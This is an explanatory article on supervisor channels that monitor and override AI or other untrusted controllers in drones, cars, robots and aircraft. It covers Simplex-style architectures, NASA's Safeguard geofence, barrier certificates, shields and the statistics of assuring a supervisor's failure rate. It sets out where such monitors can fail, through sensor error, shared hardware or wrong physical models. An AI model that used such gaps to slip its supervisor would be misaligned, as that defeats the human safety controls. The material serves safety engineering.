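# Supervisor channels for AI systems: simple monitors, learned supervisors and which of them should carry the safety claim

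## What is a supervisor channel, and when is it AI-agnostic?

A supervisor channel is a separate part of a system that checks what an AI component does while the system runs, and can block, limit or replace the component's output when necessary for safety. Engineers also call it a guard, a monitor or a checker. The idea predates modern machine learning. When a controller is too complicated to be shown to be safe, engineers add a simpler component beside it and base the safety claim on that component. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe the general aim as an architecture that mixes trusted and untrusted elements and can still be considered safe overall.

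A supervisor is AI-agnostic when its safety argument assumes nothing about how the AI component it supervises works internally. The supervisor may itself use AI. The term has no settled definition and is easily misread as "contains no AI".

### The geofenced drone

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a drone flown by AI. A conventional navigation system, with no learned part, computes the drone's position and compares it with a geofence, a virtual perimeter around the airspace where the drone is allowed to fly. If the drone is about to leave, a conventional guidance function overrides the AI and keeps the drone inside. The AI is the primary channel, the part that does the main task. The navigation check is the supervisor, and the guidance function is the backup, the trusted action or controller that the supervisor hands over to.

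The example draws on real hardware, though no single device matches it exactly. Stevens and Atkins (2016) worked on the override half in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, which describes a geofence that is independent of the autopilot and has its own guidance modes. For the geofence itself, Bloomfield and Rushby cite Safeguard, a device from NASA's Langley Research Center that warns and then ends the flight, but never steers.

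Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that the geofences already on many commercial drones typically run as software alongside the autopilot, on the same processor and with the same sensors. If the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. The reason to build a separate device is to avoid this kind of common-cause failure, in which two channels fail together for a shared reason.

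*SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes Safeguard, a box carried on a drone with its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors, altimeter and processor. Before the flight, the operator loads polygons that mark where the drone must stay and where it must not go, plus a few numbers on how the drone moves. During the flight, the box needs no input from any other system on board. One of its two control lines carries a warning to the autopilot, and the other runs to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for instance by cutting a battery cable with an electrically triggered cutter. Both lines start in a "violation" state and change to "compliant" only when the box has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits, so a drone whose Safeguard has not initialised properly cannot take off.

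The supervisor therefore works only from a position, a velocity, an attitude and a map of lines. It has no camera and no information about what the AI is doing or why. An AI pilot, by contrast, would have detailed sensor data, a mission, and command of the motors until the supervisor intervenes. Safeguard's backup has no sensors and can take only one action.

The operator defines a hard boundary that the drone must never cross. Safeguard continually recomputes ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel after its motors lose power, from the drone's current motion and parameters such as mass and drag. It cuts the motors at the terminate boundary, which lies ε inside the hard boundary. The warning boundary lies ρε inside the hard boundary, where ρ is a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses. If ε is 30 metres and ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 45 metres from the hard boundary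 and the cut comes at 30 metres, which leaves the autopilot 15 metres in which to turn. If the drone turns in time, it keeps flying; otherwise, Safeguard cuts the motors and the drone comes down inside the hard boundary. The safety argument therefore depends on the cut and not on how the autopilot behaves.

NASA demonstrated the cut on a drone that flew a search pattern and headed straight for its objective. Safeguard activated its terminate function, and the drone dropped into a net, damaged but possibly repairable. Nobody could use such a crude backup on an airliner, but it is acceptable on a drone because, as Dill and colleagues state early on, losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a catastrophe. The harm depends on what the aircraft lands on.

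NASA tested Safeguard on commercial drones with several dissimilar autopilots, but none of the published flights had an AI pilot. Its use for AI rests on the inference that a box that takes no in-flight input from the autopilot should work the same way whatever is flying the aircraft. The inference looks sound, but an AI-agnostic monitor still makes assumptions. Safeguard needs correct figures for the aircraft's mass, lift and drag. Its termination mechanism also has to suit the vehicle, since a fixed-wing aircraft can glide a long way without power and may need its control surfaces forced over as well. These assumptions are about the airframe, so they hold or fail regardless of whether the pilot is a human, a conventional autopilot or a neural network.

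### Failure, and the case against it

Bloomfield and Rushby start from several everyday words that engineers of dependable systems use in exact senses. A fault is a defect or disturbance that can cause an error, such as a mistake in the code or a tall building that blocks the satellite signal. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as a position estimate that is off by 80 metres. A failure occurs when the system's external behaviour differs from what it should be. A fault can lie dormant for years without causing an error, and a good design can catch an error before it leads to a failure.

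The terms "fault" and "failure" apply at each level of a system. A failure of the primary channel is a fault in the larger system. The supervisor is there to stop that fault from becoming a failure of the whole system.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS* (Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues) identifies the hazard for a geofence as a breach of the geographical limits. The consequence is a loss of safety margin, and the severity is potentially catastrophic. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Under this definition, the hazard was present as soon as the aircraft entered that airspace, whether or not anything was in its way.

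Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that dangerous failures will stay below a stated rate. An assurance case is the structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that documents this justification. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance more widely, as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. A supervisor can usually deliver only the part about risk. Dill and colleagues state that Safeguard gives no assurance that the drone will carry out its mission, and it could keep the drone safe by grounding it on every flight.

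Safeguard also shows what an assurance case must cover. The claim that the drone never crosses a hard boundary is true only if the position estimate is good enough, the stored polygons are right, the code that compares the two is right, and the cut stops the aircraft within ε. The evidence for the code is strong. The team proved many of the core functions correct in an interactive theorem prover. Dill and colleagues report that the team then compared the running code with its formal specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. The proofs hold for infinitely precise numbers, which computers do not have, so the team also checked that the code and specification disagreed only very close to a polygon's edge, if at all.

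The other premises had less support. At the time of the earlier paper, several hardware components were off-the-shelf parts with no reliability estimates, and the calculation of ε did not yet include measured wind conditions. So although the software had been checked very carefully, nobody had grounds to state an overall failure rate for the device that contained it. A safety case is about as strong as its weakest premise, which in a supervisor will often be about a sensor or a physical model.

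The natural measure of a protective function is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when it is needed. If a fleet of drones heads for the boundary N times a year and the supervisor's pfd is p, the expected number of escapes a year is N × p.

Bloomfield and Rushby assign rough failure probabilities to terms that engineers otherwise use loosely: about 10⁻³ for weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ for modest, 10⁻⁹ for strong and 10⁻¹² for "exceptional". They call the figures speculative, but the figures do show how far apart the levels are. If they are read as probabilities of failure on demand (pfds), a fleet with a thousand demands a year would have roughly one escape a year under weak assurance, one in a thousand years under modest assurance and one in a million years under strong assurance. Testing alone cannot come close to demonstrating the smallest of these probabilities,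 so claims at those levels depend heavily on the structure of the argument.

### What the supervisor assumes, and what it contains

A supervisor can be conventional or learned, depending on what its designers put in it, and either kind can be AI-agnostic or not, depending on the assumptions about the primary channel in its safety argument. This gives four combinations. Safeguard is a real device, and the other three entries are illustrative examples for the same drone.

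| | Treats the primary channel as a black box | Relies on the primary channel's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional supervisor | Safeguard: position against polygon, then a power cut | A hand-written rule that triggers the backup when a value inside the flight network leaves the range recorded in training |
| Learned supervisor | A trained image classifier with its own downward camera that blocks descent when it detects people below | A small trained classifier that reads the flight network's internal values and estimates whether the network has misjudged the landing site |

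One way to test whether a supervisor belongs in the left-hand column is to imagine replacing the primary channel with a completely different one. If the safety argument still holds unchanged, the supervisor is AI-agnostic. The downward camera appears to pass, because its classifier detects whether people are below, and its output does not depend on how the flight network decided to descend.

A supervisor can be agnostic about the primary channel's mechanism while its measured reliability still depends on the primary channel's behaviour. This is a problem especially for learned supervisors. A pfd is an average over the demands that actually occur, and the primary channel influences which demands occur. If a new flight network preferred to land at dusk, or in car parks, the classifier would receive a different mix of scenes, and its error rate could change even though nobody had modified it.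 Safeguard has some of the same exposure, because a pilot that flies between tall buildings gives it worse satellite signals. But its calculation of ε is meant to bound how far the drone can travel, whatever brought it to the boundary, while an average error rate on test images provides no such bound.

The hand-written rule on internal values has the reverse problem. Its code is very simple because it only compares a number with a limit, but its safety argument is much harder. That argument needs the premise that unusual values inside this particular network are associated with danger, and the engineers would have to establish this again after every retraining. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that work on linking concepts to individual neurons still falls short of what assurance requires.

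### Assuredly and unassuredly guarded systems

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no AI for perception or action, and "unassuredly guarded" if they do. The geofenced drone is assuredly guarded, because its guard needs only a position and a polygon. A self-driving car is much harder to guard this way, because a guard has to detect a cyclist to judge whether the car is about to hit one, and the methods that detect cyclists well are learned.

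"Unassuredly" describes the state of the evidence. A learned guard on a car might prevent far more collisions than any conventional one, and the system would still be unassuredly guarded as long as nobody could justify a low enough failure rate for the guard. (Whether engineers can earn that kind of trust in AI components at all is in dispute.)

This distinction differs from the one between AI-agnostic supervisors and other supervisors. The drone with the downward camera has an AI-agnostic supervisor but is unassuredly guarded. The rule on internal values is harder to classify. It contains no AI, but the numbers it uses come from the primary channel's own perception, so it would be odd to count the result as assured.

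Safeguard is on the good side of both lines because its hazard is unusually easy to specify and measure. The danger could be drawn on a map before take-off, and conventional instruments, though of a higher grade than most drones carry, could measure the distance to it. Safeguard has no input that would detect a person standing in the permitted field. NASA's companion project, ICAROUS, is software that also avoids collisions with other known aircraft. Dill and colleagues describe the two as complementary, since ICAROUS has the authority to decide and steer, while Safeguard provides the independent, highly assured monitoring that ICAROUS lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same dilemma across the whole field, where engineers can assure only the cruder guards. A supervisor has to take in enough of the world to recognise danger while staying simple enough for somebody to justify the claim that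 it will.

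## How can a simple supervisor keep a complex system safe?

Safeguard can ignore the autopilot because it cuts the motors while the drone still has room to come down inside the hard boundary. This design is an instance of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In Simplex, an unverified controller runs the system as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe.

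### From safe upgrades to untrusted controllers

Simplex began as a way to upgrade software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and the military to be able to change control software while it was running. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority output. But copies share the same bugs, and voting gets in the way of upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, any errors caused by a bug in the new version become the majority output.

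Sha and colleagues therefore stopped comparing outputs and monitored the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within stated limits. A trusted safety unit sits between the new software and the rest of the system, and can hold the plant in a safe state if the new software malfunctions. The team demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The team reports that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

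Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified component, which allows it to move items but not to add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, a verified program goes through the list once to check whether it is in order. If it is not, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, and Sha notes that this holds even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

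Controlling a physical system is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha therefore checks a weaker condition, which is whether the command would leave the system within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. If it would, the command goes through, however odd it looks. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

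*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for learned controllers as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it has authority over the physical system only if the runtime check allows it.

### The argument as an invariant

Simplex papers call the primary channel the advanced controller and the backup the baseline controller. The supervisor is the switching logic that decides which controller is in control. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which the baseline controller can satisfy the safety requirement.

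Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, make this exact. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system is in state s and receives command a. Let β(s) be the command that the baseline controller gives in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states for which two things are true:

- no state in R is also in U;
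- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

The second condition means that if the baseline controller takes over while the system is in R, the system stays in R for as long as that controller is in charge. At each step, the switching logic checks whether f(s, a) is in R, where a is the advanced controller's command. If it is, the switching logic lets the command through. Otherwise, it applies β(s) instead.

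The safety argument relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Here the invariant is that the system is in R, which contains no unsafe states. Suppose the system is in R now. If the advanced controller's command passes the check, the next state is in R because the check has established that. If the command fails, the baseline controller acts, and the next state is in R by the second condition.

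This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller chose its command, so the supervisor is AI-agnostic. The argument also requires an early switch, before the system leaves the recoverable region. A car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a wall has already left that region, even though it has not hit anything yet, because it can no longer stop in time.

The argument does need the following assumptions:

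- The system starts in R.
- The supervisor knows the state of the system, or knows how wrong its estimate can be. Phan and colleagues assume full knowledge of the state, and note that reconstructing it from past readings is error-prone.
- The model f is right, or wrong by no more than a known amount. The model has to cover things like friction and wind, and any movement of other objects that could take the system out of R.
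- The check and the handover finish in time, even if the advanced controller hangs or uses more processor time than it should.
- There is a safe state to reach, or a safe pattern to repeat, and the baseline controller can keep the system there indefinitely.
- The baseline controller behaves as its proof requires, and the brakes or control surfaces respond when it uses them.
- The switching logic is correct, and faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt or bypass it, which is a matter of isolation and of proof about the supervisor's own code.
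- U contains every state that counts as harm.

Maderbacher and colleagues complain that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified baseline controller and correct switching logic. Verifying them is hard because the proof has to cover unlimited time. For systems that combine continuous motion with discrete modes, no general procedure can decide which states are reachable. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain them, then try to show that this set has stopped growing. Errors accumulate, and the region proven safe is often smaller than the true safe region, so the supervisor intervenes when it does not need to.

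Their remedy is to extend the proven region during operation. When a command from the advanced controller would take the system outside the region, the baseline controller takes over as usual, and a tool tries to prove that the baseline controller could also have kept the system safe from the state outside. If the proof succeeds, the tool adds that state to the region, and the supervisor no longer intervenes there. If it fails, the tool searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region.

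### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. One of its rules sets the longitudinal distance that a car must keep from whatever is ahead. The rule assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it is allowed to during a response time ρ, and only then brakes. For a stationary obstacle, the minimum distance is

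d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where v is the car's speed, a its greatest acceleration and b the braking it can rely on. Take a car at 10 m/s that may accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.2 s before it brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 2.04 m during the response time and reaches 10.4 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.82 m. The total is about 12.9 m, so a supervisor that knows the distance exactly has to start the handover when the gap falls to that figure.

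In Simplex terms, the driving AI is the advanced controller and full braking is the baseline. A car that is already braking can stop from 10 m/s in 10 m, so the recoverable region at that speed is every gap above 10 m. The other 2.9 m allow for the 0.2 s in which the AI may still be accelerating. That time has to cover the wait until the supervisor's next check, the calculation, and the delay before the brakes take effect.

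Sensing error adds directly to the trigger distance. If the sensor may overstate the gap by 0.5 m, a reading of 13.4 m could mean a true gap of 12.9 m, so the trigger has to move out to about 13.4 m. As a result, a car with an accurate reading will sometimes brake half a metre earlier than it needs to.

Errors in the other assumptions can cause a crash even when the code works as intended. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car that starts its handover at a true gap of 12.9 m hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s. If the brakes do deliver 5 m/s² but the response takes 0.4 s, and the AI accelerates throughout, the car hits at about 5.4 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, the car is already outside the recoverable region before the supervisor can check for them. The calculation above covers only a stationary obstacle that was present from the start.

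### Barrier certificates and shields

For a car braking in a straight line, the recoverable region is a one-line formula. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers need another way to prove that a region is safe. One way is a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state a number. The number must be negative in every unsafe state, and once it is zero or more, it must stay that way while the baseline controller is in control. After engineers have proved both properties, the supervisor only needs to calculate the number for the current state, without simulating the future. If it is zero or more, the baseline controller can keep the system safe.

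The braking car has a simple barrier certificate:

h = gap − v² / 2b

With a gap of 12 m, a speed of 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², h is 2. Under full braking, the gap and the braking distance v²/2b both shrink at v metres per second, so h stays at 2 until the car stops, 2 m short of the obstacle. A car touching the obstacle while still moving would have a negative h, so a car that starts full braking with h at zero or above cannot reach the obstacle while still moving.

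Engineers must still decide how close to zero the value can fall before the supervisor switches. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives this switching condition automatically from the certificate, using a Taylor expansion to approximate how the value changes over a short time. The condition takes little computation. The method also works with an approximate model, provided engineers can bound its error.

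The tests used simulated microgrids, small local electricity networks, with neural networks as the advanced controllers. The system stayed safe even when the neural controller received adversarial inputs. On average, the supervisor took over from an unsafe controller only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The proof guarantees safety, but the finding that the supervisor does not intervene too early comes from simulation and might not hold for another plant.

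Such a certificate also does not show how quickly the system gets away from danger. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing backup designs because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a potentially unsafe course.

Shields leave the advanced controller in charge and correct individual commands. If the car is 12.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the AI commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the RSS distance rule would require braking, because 12.5 m is less than 12.9 m. A shield could instead cut the acceleration to just under 1.2 m/s² for the next 0.2 s, since the car would then need no more than 12.5 m to stop. The safety argument is the same as before, because the shield allows a command only if the next state is recoverable.

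According to Maderbacher and colleagues, for systems with discrete states, software can compute shields from a model of the plant and a specification, using methods from model checking and game theory. For continuous systems, engineers use functions similar to barrier certificates. Some of these methods change the unsafe command as little as possible.

An advanced controller that is still learning can come to need the supervisor constantly if the supervisor corrects its mistakes but leaves them out of its training. Phan and colleagues trained neural controllers to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps per controller. In one version of the training, they replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one from the baseline controller and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, they trained the network on the unrecoverable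 command itself, with a heavy penalty, and used safe commands only to end the run. They then tested the networks without replacing any commands. The networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and the penalised networks did so in none.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that proposes an unrecoverable command loses control until someone re-enables it. That is reasonable for a software trial in a factory, but a delivery robot that had to wait for someone each time would complete few deliveries. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, retrains the neural controller while it is suspended and returns control to it automatically.

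The condition for handing control back to the neural controller has to be stricter than the absence of a reason to take over, or the two controllers would keep swapping. In one of the team's examples, a simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake from that speed to a stop in 0.2 m. It has to stay 0.2 m away from obstacles, and the team adds 1 cm for the blind spots between its 32 distance sensors. So at full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring the nearest reading below 0.41 m. The neural controller gets control back only at 0.81 m, which guarantees it at least four time steps before another takeover.

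While the baseline controller drives, the supervisor's companion module simulates what the neural controller would have done and penalises unrecoverable commands. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs from random starting points. The team then tested the neural controller on its own from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, 100 of these runs would have triggered a takeover and 865 reached the target. After about 71,000 retraining updates, 8 would have triggered a takeover and 970 reached the target. The obstacles stood in the same places throughout, so the improvement might be smaller with obstacles in other places. The safety proof does not depend on the improvement, because the neural controller gets control back only inside the recoverable region and the supervisor keeps checking it.

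Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once it is delivered, so the baseline can only switch the pump off. The team deliberately under-trained the neural controller, and the baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. The recoverable region in this study protects only against dangerously low blood sugar. A pump that stayed off permanently would satisfy the proof while the patient's blood sugar climbed, so the protection the proof offers depends heavily on the choice of U.

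### Checking each backup plan at runtime

The designs so far need a baseline controller that somebody has verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their baseline controller can be a neural network, and it can be wrong, because the supervisor checks every plan it produces. At each time step:

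1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with this proposal and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The supervisor simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout and would stay safe for ever if the last command were repeated.
4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the supervisor keeps the sequence it already has.
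5. The supervisor carries out the first command of the sequence it now holds, and moves on to the next.

The invariant is that the supervisor always holds a plan that is safe from the current state. This is true at the start if the system begins with a safe plan, such as robots standing still or aircraft flying in separate circles. After that, the supervisor either continues with its safe plan or replaces it with another safe one. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is then safe whatever the two controllers output.

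Under this proof, safety depends on the supervisor, which needs a correct check and an accurate model that it can run quickly. A slow check makes the system perform worse but not unsafe, because the system can still follow the old plan. If the state or the model is uncertain, one simulation is not enough, and the supervisor has to calculate every state that the system might reach. On an ordinary laptop, this calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds for seven simulated robots with sensor error, and about 2 milliseconds with disturbances to their motion.

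A supervisor could keep the robots safe by rejecting every new plan, but then they would stand still. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps control at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan. Few real components would meet these conditions, and how often a real supervisor intervenes must be measured experimentally.

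In a simulation with 12 robots crossing a circle, the supervisor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

The team also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. The supervisor enforced 1,500 feet of horizontal separation, three times the usual 500-foot standard for a near mid-air collision.

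| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four aircraft stayed safe with or without the supervisor, but they took much wider detours under the networks alone. With 15 aircraft, the supervised group flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

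The half-foot margin in the last case would give little protection in real flight. It is enough in the simulation because the supervisor predicts the flight with the same model that moves the simulated aircraft, and the team did not add the sensor errors and disturbances it had tried on the robots. Computing time could also be a problem. The team's software simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time and makes a decision every two seconds. In those two seconds, it could predict 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about seven seconds for 15 aircraft simulated one after another. A real group would probably need faster code or parallel processors to keep the supervisor from falling back on old plans.

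### A nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) puts a supervisor on a real robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini that inspects nuclear sites. Standard navigation software plans the route and drives. A separate safety program reads the robot's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and applies a single rule, that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. When the program sends a stop signal, an override component replaces every driving command with zero velocity.

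The team used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the safety program records an obstacle as too close, it eventually records the robot as stopped. They also proved that a model of the override component outputs zero velocity whenever there is a stop request and otherwise passes commands through unchanged.

These proofs fall well short of showing that the robot will not hit anything. The requirement uses the word "immediately", but the proof establishes only "eventually", because the model checker could not express explicit deadlines. The proof covers the program's beliefs but not the LiDAR processing or the physics of stopping. The physics matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed while the 5 cm threshold is fixed. Even with no delay and the 5 m/s² deceleration from the car example, a robot can stop within 5 cm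 only if it is moving at about 0.7 m/s or less. The proof about the override component applies to a model of it, not to the Python program that runs on the robot.

Testing covered some of this gap. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software, and the safety program still triggered several times afterwards. In a university laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. Benjumea and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran, so the result cannot support an estimate of the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

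The paper also describes other limits. In the prototype, the safety program shares its LiDAR and computing hardware with the navigation software it supervises, although the plan is to separate the two eventually. Stopping also does not guarantee safety if the robot stops near something hazardous. For a robot in a radioactive store, the assumption that it can reach a safe state may need as much work as the code.

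### The F-16 ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has had far more operational use. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The primary channel is a human pilot, who is at least as hard to verify as a neural network and can lose consciousness under high acceleration. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit reports a case in which a trainee blacked out and the system flew the recovery manoeuvre.

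The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than expected.

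These real rescues are much better evidence of usefulness than any simulation, but they do not give a failure rate. Estimating the pfd would also require the number of times an aircraft was about to hit the ground and the system failed to prevent it. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, a type of accident that accounts for three quarters of all F-16 deaths. Taken at face value, 98 percent leaves 2 failures in 100, twenty times the 10⁻³ that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance. Such a system is well worth having for an air force that was losing these pilots anyway, but it would not be enough for a vehicle whose primary channel relied on it every day.

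The number of saves also doesn't measure false interventions. The designers clearly cared about these, since one of Air Combat Command's listed requirements is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a supervisor that pulled up whenever the ground was near would make the aircraft useless for low flying.

Auto GCAS relies on the same assumptions as the braking car, including a good estimate of the aircraft's state. After an F-16 crashed off Taiwan in January 2026, many people asked whether Auto GCAS, which Taiwan's F-16s did not yet have, would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

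## What makes a supervisor simple enough to assure?

An architecture like Simplex moves the safety claim from the primary channel to the supervisor. Engineers must then justify that claim, either by testing the supervisor or by analysing its design and arguing that it contains no dangerous faults. Testing works on any device, however complicated, but can only support fairly modest claims. Analysis can support much stronger claims, but only if people can understand the whole design, so the supervisor needs to be simple.

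### How far testing can go

If a supervisor's pfd is p and the demands on it are independent, the chance that it handles n demands in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A supervisor with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without failure. In classical statistics, 4,603 failure-free demands therefore give 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a real case that used this calculation. A utility company offered to show its regulator that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor met its required pfd of 10⁻³. Both sides agreed that the company's simulator could generate realistic emergencies, and the software had to handle 5,000 of them without failing. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, notably a simple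 secondary system with no software. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the same target pfd for the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

Each tenfold improvement in the claim needs about ten times as many tests:

| Claimed pfd | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence | Duration at one demand a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 3 days |
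| Below 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 32 days |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | Nearly 9 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | Nearly 9,000 years |

For systems in continuous use, engineers state a failure rate per hour instead. A commercial aircraft must have a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing for this would take about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and over a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Even that much testing would leave a lot of doubt, because after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%.

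A single failure during the test raises the number of demands needed for the 10⁻³ claim from 4,603 to 6,636. In practice, a regulator won't license a reactor system with a known fault, so engineers have to fix it and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the earlier failure, and that even a poor system would eventually pass by luck if engineers could repeat the test as often as they liked. Under their own rule, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must pass another 5,635. If the failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, which would have been the last in their version of the test, another 2,033 are enough.

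These counts are also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must pick the demands at random from an accurate profile of operation, reproduce the real environment, and judge correctly whether each test passed. For a supervisor that brakes a car, testers would have to know how often emergencies happen in the rain, at what speeds and in front of which obstacles. A simulator can easily produce millions of scenarios, but the safety claim then also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

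### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers usually have some information about a supervisor before they test it, such as its design, its proofs and the record of the team that built it. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor uses this information to choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd, and updates it as test results come in.

Nobody can justify a complete prior, but an assessor can perhaps defend one partial statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only such statements. It considers every prior that agrees with them and reports the least favourable result.

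Suppose that, after analysing a supervisor's logic, an assessor is 95% confident that it has no faults at all, so that its pfd is 0. The assessor claims nothing about the other 5%. After n failure-free demands, the chance that the next m demands also succeed is at least the minimum, over all values of x from 0 to 1, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

where θ is 0.95 and x is the pfd if there is a fault. The denominator is the chance of passing the test, and the numerator is the chance of passing the test and then surviving the m later demands. If x were large, the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if x were tiny, the fault would be unlikely to matter later. The worst case is somewhere in between. When m is ten times n, the minimum is about 0.96. An assessor who began by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely would get about 0.09. This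 is how Bloomfield and Rushby can say that, given 95% confidence in the absence of faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely.

CBI also reduces the number of tests needed for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| None (classical calculation) | 4,603 |
| 80% | 3,208 |
| 90% | 2,397 |
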